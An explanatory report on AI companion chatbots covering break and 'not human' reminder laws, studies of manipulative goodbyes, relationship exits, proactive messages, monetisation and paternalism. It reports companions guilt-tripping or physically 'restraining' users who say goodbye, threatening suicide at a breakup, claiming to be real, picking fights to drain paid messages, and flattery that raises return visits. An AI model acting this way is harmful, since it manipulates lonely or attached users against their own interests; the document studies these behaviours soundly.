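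The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction. Fines are low, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

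In the United States, the common interval between required notices is three hours. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to tell users whom the company knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's 2025 law uses the same interval for users of any age. According to Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, New York's notice must make clear that no person is writing the replies and that the AI has no human feelings.

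| Law | Whom it covers | "Take a break" | "Not human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, from July 2026 | All users of emotional companion services | Every two hours of continuous use | A general notice, and a pop-up on signs of dependence |
| New York, 2025 | All users of AI companions | None | At least every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | At least every three hours | In the same notice |
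| California, SB 1119, from July 2027 | Under-18s | "Usage reminders", with no set interval | Periodically during long interactions |
| New York, from January 2027 | Under-18s | None listed | A ban on suggesting that the chatbot is human |

California has already decided to replace its three-hour rule. SB 243 required companies to tell known minors that they were talking to an AI, show them the three-hour notice, and take measures against sexual content. SB 1119, which also sets time limits for children, deletes these three duties and replaces them with broader ones. It keeps SB 243's requirement of a protocol for users who mention suicide and the notice for anyone who could mistake the chatbot for a person.

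In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion has no date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and if that applies here, the state will have no rule on break reminders for children during the first half of 2027. Companies can avoid a gap in reminders by leaving their existing notices on. From July, the old interval would rarely matter, because a child's session will end after an hour unless a parent changes the setting.

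State laws do not usually require break reminders. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by the start of September. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some require the disclosure only at the start, while others require it to be repeated. Ten add protections for minors, often including measures against emotional manipulation or rewards for more use. Nine of the laws take effect only in 2027, so there has been little time to see what difference they make.

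### Why "take a break" and "I am not human" are different messages

SB 243 put the break reminder and the reminder that the chatbot is not human in one notice, but they address different problems. The first is based on the assumption that people lose track of time and would stop, or at least consider it, if they noticed. The second is based on the assumption that people get too attached because they forget or misunderstand what they are talking to. Either assumption could be right when the other is wrong. For example, someone can know that they are talking to software and still lose track of time.

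In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the assumption about attachment. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached despite knowing their companions weren't human. People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

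They also think the reminder could hurt. A person who feels alone and has found one source of support may feel lonelier after reading that it isn't a person. Campos-Castillo suggests that, in the most extreme case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died.

The paper contains no new data, and its arguments differ in strength. Its point that people can become attached to an AI even when they know it is artificial has good support. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One man said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". A woman who was lonely on a trip found comfort in her companion's story about eating at a local restaurant,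 even though she knew it was made up.

The claim that reminders could increase confiding is weaker. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, they learn nothing new from a reminder, so it could make them confide more or feel sadder only by making them think about that fact more. Nobody has shown how strong either effect is, and we can't tell from the suicide case whether a reminder would have made things worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

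If they are right, China's rule sends the "not human" message to the worst possible group, people who already show signs of dependence. The rule's supporters think those people need the message most. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar in Beijing, who wants systems to tell users they are talking to a machine when the users begin to confuse virtual connections with real relationships. An experiment could settle much of this by giving attached users a break reminder, a "not human" reminder, both or neither, and measuring their distress and use over several weeks.

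Some people do seem confused, though often because of what the chatbot tells them. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study told its user that it "truly existed". Another promised to find its user if it came into the real world, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". A banner every three hours is a poor remedy when the character claims to be real the rest of the time. A more direct one would be to stop the character from making such claims, which California and New York will require for minors.

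Companies that must show these notices still have some choice about when to show them. "At least every three hours" sets the longest permitted gap, so a system can show the notice during small talk at two hours and forty minutes if waiting risks interrupting a conversation about a death. Break reminders need the same care, because a cheerful question about taking a break could feel like a dismissal to someone who has just said they want to die.

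The Chinese rules let the companion character deliver the time reminder. The user may then take it as a sign of affection, or the character may add that it hates to see them go. A plain notice from the app, outside the story, avoids both problems, though people may find it easier to ignore.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, although they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A goodbye gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave and a last chance to persuade them to stay.

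To see how apps use that chance, the researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six popular ones, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
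| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

Five of the six apps did it at least some of the time. The widely quoted figure of 37 percent is the average for those five, or 374 farewells out of 1,000. Including the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 percent. No real user wrote any of the 1,200 farewells, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells".

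The figure is also a share of farewells and not of conversations. If people on the five apps say goodbye about as often as in the three sets of records, the share of conversations with a manipulative goodbye would be roughly:

0.12 × 0.37 ≈ 4 percent, up to 0.23 × 0.37 ≈ 9 percent

That is still a lot of conversations on apps with millions of users, and they are probably the longer ones.

De Freitas and his co-authors think some companies deliberately exploit the moment when a user says goodbye, but their test can't show intent. On several of the apps, users write the characters, and a language model that has learned from romantic fiction may produce a clinging reply that nobody asked for. The goodbyes in the test also came unusually early, when a polite person might say "You're leaving already?" But a company is responsible for its product's replies whether or not it intended them, and Flourish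 shows that an app can avoid clinging ones. It produced none in 200 conversations, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5 percent.

### What keeps people talking

In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies keep people chatting. Each participant chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

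In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated on a 100-point scale whether they would want to stop using the app. The neutral reply had slightly different wording in that experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
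| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement seems to refer to the number of messages, which rose from a baseline of almost zero. Time in the conversation rose about sixfold, by 82 seconds. The experiment can't show how often a delay of that length leads to another hour of conversation, because nobody could stay for more than ten minutes.

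Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone with a train to catch would probably be harder to keep in the conversation, while someone who is lonely and doesn't want to go to bed might be easier.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the curiosity reply made people more curious but left their enjoyment unchanged, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. The more forceful replies made some people angry enough to argue. Among 250 people who wrote back to a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it. Some were polite even to the character that had grabbed their arm, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

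The curiosity reply is the most worrying of the five for a designer. It kept people in the chat longest and drew the most further messages, yet people who read it were no more likely to want to quit the app than those who read the neutral goodbye. Customers will hold it against a company if its character begs, but apparently not if it teases. A team that tests different goodbyes and keeps whichever produces the most messages could choose this one without intending to manipulate anybody.

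Chinese law seems to forbid prolonging a conversation after a user says goodbye. Under Article 19 of the measures, once a user asks to leave by a button, a voice command or a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not delay them by continuing the interaction. It is unclear whether "I'm heading off now" counts as such a request. SB 1119's rule against discouraging breaks also covers suggestions that the user needs to return often, but it protects only children.

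### Leaving a relationship

Ending a chat for the evening is easier than ending a relationship with an AI companion. Of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants, ten were still with their companion and six had ended the relationship. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the study doesn't rely only on what participants remembered.

One woman started a relationship with a Character.AI character who seemed like a gentleman, not knowing that the book he came from portrayed him as mentally ill. He became possessive and told her what not to wear to a party. When she wanted to break up, he threatened to kill himself. She said this scared her a lot even though she knew he wasn't real, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

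Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support. The farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later to find material for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

A third participant's AI boyfriend would start arguments and then block her, and she used up her free daily messages winning him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, "and then you have to pay for more." The character's behaviour and the usage cap together led to a sale, whether or not anyone planned it.

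Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence is what the chatbots wrote, which can't establish what the companies intended. Some participants had formed relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers presumably didn't intend to build a jealous partner. The study also can't show how common these experiences are, because it had 16 participants and the researchers found several of them through their public posts. It does show that a company should test what its characters say when someone tries to end the relationship, because an ordinary safety test that stops after a few messages would miss those replies.

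### Messages nobody asked for

A friend who hears about a quarrel one night may ask the next day how things went. People value this because it means the friend was thinking of them. The same message from a chatbot can give the same pleasure, although the company may have scheduled it to bring the user back to the app.

One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study suspected that her AI companion's occasional messages were "partly the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". Over time, though, she came to believe that he might need company more than she did, since he could feel alive only when they talked. Another participant was visiting her boyfriend when her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person and not with the AI.

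Proactive messages undo one advantage of talking to a machine, which is that the user can choose when to do it. They also make time limits less effective, because someone who has decided to use a companion less has to make that decision again each time a message arrives.

Two US states have chosen strict rules for children. SB 1119 turns push notifications off by default. New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s from January, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These include "unprompted emotion-based questions" and content that goes beyond a direct response to a prompt, according to a summary of the bill that the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote before the signing. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs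 youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

Taken literally, that wording covers far more than notifications. A maths tutoring chatbot that follows a correct answer with "Want to try a harder one?" goes beyond a direct response. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told reporters that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear.

The bill also bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 15-year-old talks about self-harm one evening, a chatbot that asks about it the next afternoon might break both rules. There is a case for barring that follow-up, because it should come from a person. But the restriction makes it more important for the chatbot to help the teenager reach someone on the first evening.

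Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, have better reasons to write first, because they do things for the user between conversations and sometimes need an answer. If an agent finds at 2 a.m. that the user's 7 a.m. flight is cancelled and only a few seats are left on the next one, it should wake them, but news of a cheaper jacket should wait. The decision should depend on what the user loses if the message waits until they next open the app. Users almost always lose nothing when a companion's question about a job interview waits until then.

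Agents can also create their own reasons to get in touch. An agent that has booked a restaurant could report the booking and stop, or it could also send three more suggestions, a reminder to look at them and a question about dessert. Each message might seem helpful by itself, but a user who gets five a day will probably turn notifications off and then miss an important one, such as a flight cancellation.

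A few rules would prevent most of these problems:

- Ask permission separately for each type of message, so that a user can accept warnings about travel and refuse "thinking of you".
- Put the content in the notification. "Your 7:00 flight is cancelled" lets people decide whether to open the app, while "I have something to tell you" is the curiosity hook again.
- Collect anything that can wait into one message, at an hour the user picks.
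- If the user doesn't answer an optional message, don't send another about the same thing.
- Never mention how long the user has been away or how the chatbot feels about it.

### How a model can show restraint

Pop-ups and notification settings don't cover the model's own writing, which makes up most of a conversation. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that ended almost every message with another question. When one man told his companion that he felt better after talking about a bad mood, which could have been a natural place to stop, she asked him to tell her more about how he was feeling now.

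Follow-up questions can be useful. If someone asks for a train to Leeds, the model may need to ask which day, and offering to look up the return journey could save the user a message. But if the model adds that most travellers make one expensive mistake on this route and doesn't say which, it is withholding information to get another reply. If an answer is complete without its last sentence, the model should include that sentence only when this particular user is likely to want it.

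| Situation | Restrained reply | Hook | Nagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Give the result and stop | Hint at a problem without naming it | Advise the user to spend less time online |
| The user says goodnight | A short goodnight | "Before you go…" | A lecture on sleep |
| The user mentions an early start and it is 1 a.m. | Offer once to pick this up tomorrow | Open a new topic | Repeat the offer in every reply |
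| The user has already turned down a break | Carry on as normal | Praise them for staying | Ask again ten minutes later |
| The user ends the relationship | Accept it and say how to export or delete the chats | Plead, or threaten self-harm | Demand to know whether they are sure |

Suggesting rest works best when the user has supplied the reason. A suggestion based only on the time can easily be wrong, because the user may be working a night shift or be in another time zone. If the user has said they have to be up at six, the model can mention that without guessing. An adult who continues after that has made a choice, and the model should raise it again only if something changes, for instance if the user says they feel ill.

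Restraint also matters when a user keeps asking the same question. Someone worried about a mole may ask whether it could be cancer, feel better for a few minutes and then ask again. Each new answer, even a correct one, reinforces the asking. By the fifth time, the model could kindly say that it has nothing to add and help the user book an appointment. It would stay available for anything else, so the person still has company during a bad night.

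A model should rarely end a chat unless the user has asked it to. If it can close conversations on its own judgement, users face a limit that nobody announced and that may vary from day to day. A company that wants a firm limit should set it openly and warn users before the chat ends. A model can let a conversation finish without closing it by giving a complete answer and not prompting the user to continue.

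No experiment described here varied how often a model suggests stopping, so nobody knows how often it can do so before people get irritated. In the goodbye experiment, participants who felt that Jessie was trying to control them got angry, and some stayed to argue with her. A chatbot that keeps telling people to go to bed could provoke the same reaction and keep them up later.

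## Weighing restraint against the incentives for more use

A chatbot that answers "goodnight" with a short goodnight gets fewer messages than one that tries to keep the user talking. Whether this costs the company money depends on how it charges, and some companies profit more from shorter conversations.

### What an extra hour is worth

Suppose an hour of chat costs a company 10 cents in computing. A customer pays nothing more for an extra hour under a flat subscription, but might pay 30 cents under metered pricing. A free product can earn money from ads instead. OpenAI's early price for ads in ChatGPT was about $60 per 1,000 views, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*, so four ads in an hour would bring in 24 cents.

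| Business | Revenue from one extra hour | Computing cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $0 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Metered pricing | $0.30 | $0.10 | +$0.20 |
| Advertising, four ads | $0.24 | $0.10 | +$0.14 |

Of these figures, only the ad price is real. The result for advertising also depends on how many ads appear, and with one ad an hour the company would lose 4 cents.

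A flat-rate seller loses money on every extra hour but needs customers to renew, and people are more likely to keep paying for something they use often. Suppose subscribers who open the app once a week have a 10 percent chance of cancelling each month, and those who open it daily have a 5 percent chance. On average they would stay for 1/0.10 = 10 months and 1/0.05 = 20 months. At $20 a month, three typical subscribers would be worth:

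| Subscriber | Hours a month | Monthly profit | Months | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour once a week | 4 | $19.60 | 10 | $196 |
| Ten minutes every day | 5 | $19.50 | 20 | $390 |
| Two hours every day | 60 | $14.00 | 20 | $280 |

This company's best customer visits every day but stays only briefly. People use a good weather forecast the same way, so the company's interest and the user's can coincide.

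If long use made the two-hour subscriber so attached that their monthly chance of cancelling was only 3 percent, they would stay for 33 months and bring in about $467, more than anyone else in the table. A flat price therefore gives a company a reason to discourage long conversations, but not dependence, and that reason weakens as computing gets cheaper.

Most companion apps are free to start and charge for extras or a subscription. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that such apps earn about 3 cents per hour of use, and could earn five times as much by advertising the way social media platforms do. At 15 cents per hour, an app would need about 67 hours of conversation to bring in $10, instead of 333, so each additional hour would matter much more to the company.

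### Advertising in chatbots today

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Microsoft had ads in its Copilot chatbot before ChatGPT had them. OpenAI followed in February 2026, after announcing in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) a test for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads.

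OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that, according to the company's finance chief, the figure had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These figures scale up recent sales to a full year, so one big shopping day can inflate them. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

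More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. On average, each of them brings in very little from ads:

$3 billion / 1.2 billion = $2.50 a year, or about 21 cents a month

A $20 subscription brings in nearly a hundred times the average ad revenue of 21 cents per user. That average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries without them, so a user who does see ads brings in more than 21 cents. Still, OpenAI probably gains much more at present when a free user subscribes than when one keeps chatting.

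An extra hour of chat may also carry no ads. OpenAI planned to put an ad below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, the system uses a language model to infer from several messages what a user wants, and then runs an auction. Someone who compares tents for five minutes may therefore bring in more ad revenue than someone who talks about a breakup for two hours. OpenAI also ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as mental health, and said that during the test it would show none to users it believed to be under 18.

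Advertising gives a company more reason to steer conversations than to prolong them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

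Advertising also gives a company much less financial reason to cap free use, because that use then earns money as well as costing it. When OpenAI began testing ads, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. That option may have changed since August, when the company made text chats unlimited for free users.

Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for getting people to use its product longer and more often. Anthropic hasn't ruled out introducing ads later, but says it would explain why.

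### What developers say they aim for

In its August 2025 post about ChatGPT's goals, OpenAI said it cares less about how much time people spend in the product than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It added that less time is often a sign that the product worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. For a tool, return visits are a better measure than minutes of use. But a company that charges a flat rate would also pick this measure to increase its profits, and it is one of the two measures that Anthropic warns about.

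Return visits are hard to interpret because the records don't show whether a person came back because yesterday's advice worked or because yesterday's reassurance wore off. Flattery can also increase visits. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which people said they were more likely to return to a flattering AI with similar questions. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise to the other person in a conflict.

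A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant brings more people back could select for flattery without intending to. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update in 2025, and says it has since changed how it uses feedback and is working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and to avoid paternalism. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to benefiting users rather than pursuing revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That commitment doesn't settle hard cases, such as whether a third hour of role-play benefits the user. OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

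*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may never want to learn to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good. The passage also warns against moralising and imposing one idea of what is good for everyone.

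Unlike a count of visits, this test can distinguish between two people who use a chatbot equally often. But it is harder to apply, because the model has to predict within one conversation what the person would say on reflection, and the passage gives no measure of how often those predictions are right. Anthropic could find out more by asking users a month later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

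### What outsiders can check

Some of these commitments are easy to test from outside. Others depend on records that only the company has.

| Commitment | What an outsider can test | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Whether replies end in hooks, and what notifications ChatGPT sends | Which measures decide whether a new version goes out |
| Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers | Whether the same prompts get different answers with ads on and off | Whether ad revenue affected training |
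| No ads near mental health topics | What test accounts see | How often the filter fails for real users |
| Claude has no ads | What appears on the screen | Whether the company is reconsidering |
| Claude does not foster excessive reliance | How it responds in test conversations that last for weeks | How real users' habits change over the years |

The comparison with ads on and off would need many repeated prompts, because the model's answers vary even when the ad setting stays the same. It also couldn't reveal an influence on both versions, such as training that made the model mention products more often to everyone.

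*OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators could require regular independent audits of AI advertising and strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that shape the model's behaviour. To audit engagement, an auditor would mainly need to see the company's experiments. The most persuasive evidence of restraint would be a change that the company rejected because it was bad for users, even though it brought more of them back.

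Developers occasionally publish their goals. Knox, Bradford and colleagues note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in Asia in 2014, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Most companies say less, so critics must infer their goals from how the products behave.

### The argument that effort is worth keeping

*Against Frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) makes the broadest case for restraint. It argues that AI's greatest strength, removing friction from work and relationships, is also a liability, because people gain some things from doing an activity rather than from its result. In its view, people could lose the struggles that teach them, the loneliness that prompts them to connect with others and the labour that gives life meaning.

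The claim about learning has the best evidence. It draws on "desirable difficulties", and the Turkish maths trial found the predicted harm when students could get answers too easily.

The claim about loneliness is more surprising. Loneliness can work somewhat like hunger, as an unpleasant feeling that moves people to look for what they need. Someone who feels lonely may call a sister they have been neglecting. If a chatbot eases the loneliness first, they may never call, and the sister loses that conversation too. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw others more during two weeks without AI, which fits this argument, but most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so something else may explain the result.

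Loneliness can prompt people to seek company, but that only helps those who can find it. A housebound widower whose friends have died doesn't become better connected by feeling worse. Loneliness can also make people wary of others, and a chatbot may then help them practise talking, as it did for the teenager who went on to talk to a crush. Relief from a chatbot probably replaces phone calls for some people and leads to them for others.

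The claim about meaning depends partly on values. Suppose a man struggles for two weeks over a speech for his daughter's wedding, when an AI could have written one in ten seconds that the guests would have liked better. Many people would still prefer the father's own speech, some wouldn't, and no experiment could show that either group is mistaken. Almost nobody thinks all effort is valuable, and few people would choose to wash their sheets by hand, but people disagree about which efforts to keep and who should choose them.

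The argument supports designing chatbots that ask students for an attempt and leave people reasons to call each other. It offers very little support for slower replies, because the father wouldn't put more of himself into the speech if he had to wait twenty seconds for the chatbot's version.

### The argument that companies profit from loneliness

Muldoon and Parke object to the business of selling companionship. A lonely person wants to feel less lonely, while the company wants that person to keep using and paying for the app. These interests partly overlap, since people value a companion that comforts them. But the company loses a customer when a user makes friends and leaves, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

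Besides habit and the loss of human relationships, they point to an imbalance of power, because the company can change the companion's personality or price once the user is attached.

Some companion apps have done things that are hard to defend. Users have received voice messages from a companion that they had to pay to unlock, with a note that sending one for the first time felt "a bit intimate". In reviews of Replika on Google's app store, researchers found roughly 800 reports of characters bringing up unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Such apps commonly sell sexual or romantic content as an extra.

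A defender can fairly reply that the incentive alone doesn't prove exploitation, because many helpers earn more when people stay unwell. A therapist loses income when a patient recovers, and few people conclude that therapy exploits suffering. But therapists have professional duties, and many have a waiting list, so a new patient replaces the one who leaves. A chatbot can talk to any number of people at once, so it has no waiting list, and the company gains nothing when someone no longer needs it.

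Another reply is that the harm may be uncommon. Muldoon and Parke offer a theory of how these products work, with examples, and say that the dynamics don't affect every user. The trials of modest daily use found little or no average harm. The examples also don't show that round-the-clock availability is the problem, since a company could stop selling locked messages and still offer replies at any hour. Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose chatbots because the financial incentives behind them are different, so their conclusions don't transfer directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

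Better data wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Muldoon and Parke think a one-sided relationship can't provide real care, however much the user enjoys it. Someone who knows the companion is software and finds the relationship worthwhile may disagree with them about what makes a relationship good.

Knox and colleagues add that relationships with AI companions lack natural endpoints. Friends move away and courses of therapy finish, but a companion can stay the same for as long as the company runs it, and some users feel guilty about abandoning it. Making the character die would be a bad solution, since children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. Some grown Tamagotchis instead found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that a similarly happy ending might make it easier for people to leave a companion.

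### Limits that people set for themselves

At noon, a woman decides to stop using her companion app after midnight because she has been tired all week. At ten past midnight, she wants to keep talking. The app can either follow her latest wish and continue or follow her earlier decision and stop.

Knox and colleagues use a cigarette to illustrate the difference between first-order and second-order desires. Giving one to a person who wants it now serves a first-order desire. If the person also wants to stop smoking, it works against a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to want or do. Odysseus faced the same conflict with the Sirens, so he asked his crew to tie him to the mast. Philosophers and economists call this self-binding, which means restricting one's own later choices because one doesn't expect to keep to a plan without help.

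Self-binding is the easiest form of restraint to defend because it gives people something they have asked for. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set limits on their phone apps used the apps less, which suggests that self-binding can also work. A chatbot could offer the same limits, with a stricter limit taking effect immediately and a looser one only the next day.

Offering a usage limit that people can lock would cost some companies very little. In the example above, a flat-rate subscriber who cut down from two hours a day to ten minutes would become more profitable if they kept subscribing. A company funded by advertising would lose revenue from that user. A flat-rate seller that says it wants people to control their time but doesn't offer such a limit is passing up a cheap way to demonstrate that commitment.

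One objection is that a lock a woman sets at noon shouldn't automatically override what she wants at midnight. She may not have known that her father would go into hospital that evening. A good lock therefore needs an exception for emergencies, though the exception will sometimes let her continue on an ordinary night. People can judge for themselves how firm they want the lock to be. Self-binding doesn't help people who would benefit from a limit but never choose one, and what to do about them is a harder question.

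### Whether limits for adults are paternalistic

Adults may spend an evening as they please, and nobody expects a publisher to make a novel stop working after two hours. A company that caps conversations for people's own good claims to know better than they do, usually based on little more than when and how long they chat. It will misjudge many of them, such as the nurse who chats late because she works nights and the person whose chats are long because they write stories for fun. Anthropic also warns in its constitution that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, because refusing help has downsides too.

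Defenders of restraint can answer that every design influences people. Someone has to decide whether the app sends notifications, what the largest button does and whether the chatbot ends each reply with a question. If those choices already push users towards longer use, removing the push doesn't override users' wishes. This argument convincingly defends short goodbyes, quiet notifications and a visible button for ending the session. It doesn't justify locking an adult out, because people can change a default in seconds but can't undo a lockout.

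OpenAI makes a related argument in the Model Spec, which gives developers who build on its models broad latitude, expecting that those who impose overly restrictive rules will do worse in an open market. Competition protects users from pointless restrictions, but it also discourages useful ones, because a person who wants to keep talking at 2 a.m. will experience both as an obstacle.

A company could survey heavy users the next morning to find out how many would welcome a limit. If 90 percent would, a default limit that people can switch off looks reasonable. The survey couldn't settle whether the company may impose the limit on the other 10 percent, because that depends on how much weight one gives to people's right to make their own mistakes.

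### People who have no other help at night

A man caring for a wife with dementia may get his first free hour at 2 a.m. His friends are asleep, he isn't suicidal, and he doesn't want to take up a crisis line's time. If his chatbot closes at midnight, he loses the only conversation available to him. Restricted hours do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, who are often the people the restriction is meant to protect.

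Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people are worse off with it than they would be without it, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed version. The chatbot might well help the carer compared with having nobody to talk to. It could still harm him compared with a version that talked to him at the same hour without flirting or begging him to stay. On this view, his situation is a strong reason to keep the chatbot available at night, but it doesn't excuse anything the chatbot says.

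Muldoon and Parke would object that the carer should have had other help. They argue that companion apps fill a gap left by declining public investment in care, and encourage people to treat loneliness as a private problem that a product can solve. They may be right about the politics, but removing the apps wouldn't fund a night service. A health authority that wants people to rely less on chatbots at night could open a line for people who are lonely but not in danger.

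People could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to limit an app's availability. Suppose a trial found that closing a companion app from midnight to six gave 1,000 users an average of 15 minutes more sleep, but left three of them without anyone to talk to on the worst night of their year. One person might favour closing it because the total benefit is large, while another might object because they think nobody should bear a loss like that so that others can sleep a little longer.

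### When users can pay to lift a limit

Many usage caps disappear for people who pay more. If extra use is good for people, this is unfair to those who can't afford it. Someone on a cheap plan may have to stop halfway through preparing for a tribunal, while a richer person in the same dispute can continue. If extra use is harmful, the richer person loses the protection of a cap.

A company can reply that long conversations cost money and that charging for them is normal, which is a fair defence of a cap meant to save computing. The cheaper alternative for users may be advertising, which OpenAI says gives more people access with fewer limits. People on low incomes could then use the product more, but the company would earn more as they saw more ads.

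The problem is greatest when the same cap is meant to protect users and sell upgrades. A company that calls a limit protective, then sells an upgrade the moment it takes effect, gives users good reason to doubt it. The pressure to buy is stronger when the user is upset, as it was for the woman who used up her daily messages making up with an AI boyfriend. A company can avoid this by never selling extra time during an emotional conversation.

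### When users move to a less careful product

A careful company that limits use may lose its heaviest users to a careless one. Whether its limit then does more good than harm depends on how many hours move and how much worse they are elsewhere. Let *m* be the share of the removed hours that move to another product, and *k* the harm of an hour there, relative to an hour with the careful company. Each hour removed prevents 1 unit of harm and adds *m* × *k* units. The limit reduces harm only if:

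*m* × *k* < 1

If half the hours removed by a limit move to another product, the limit increases total harm once that product is more than twice as harmful per hour. If a fifth move, the other product would have to be more than five times as harmful. The calculation assumes that the removed hours were harmful. Someone who was benefiting from them is worse off under the limit wherever the hours go.

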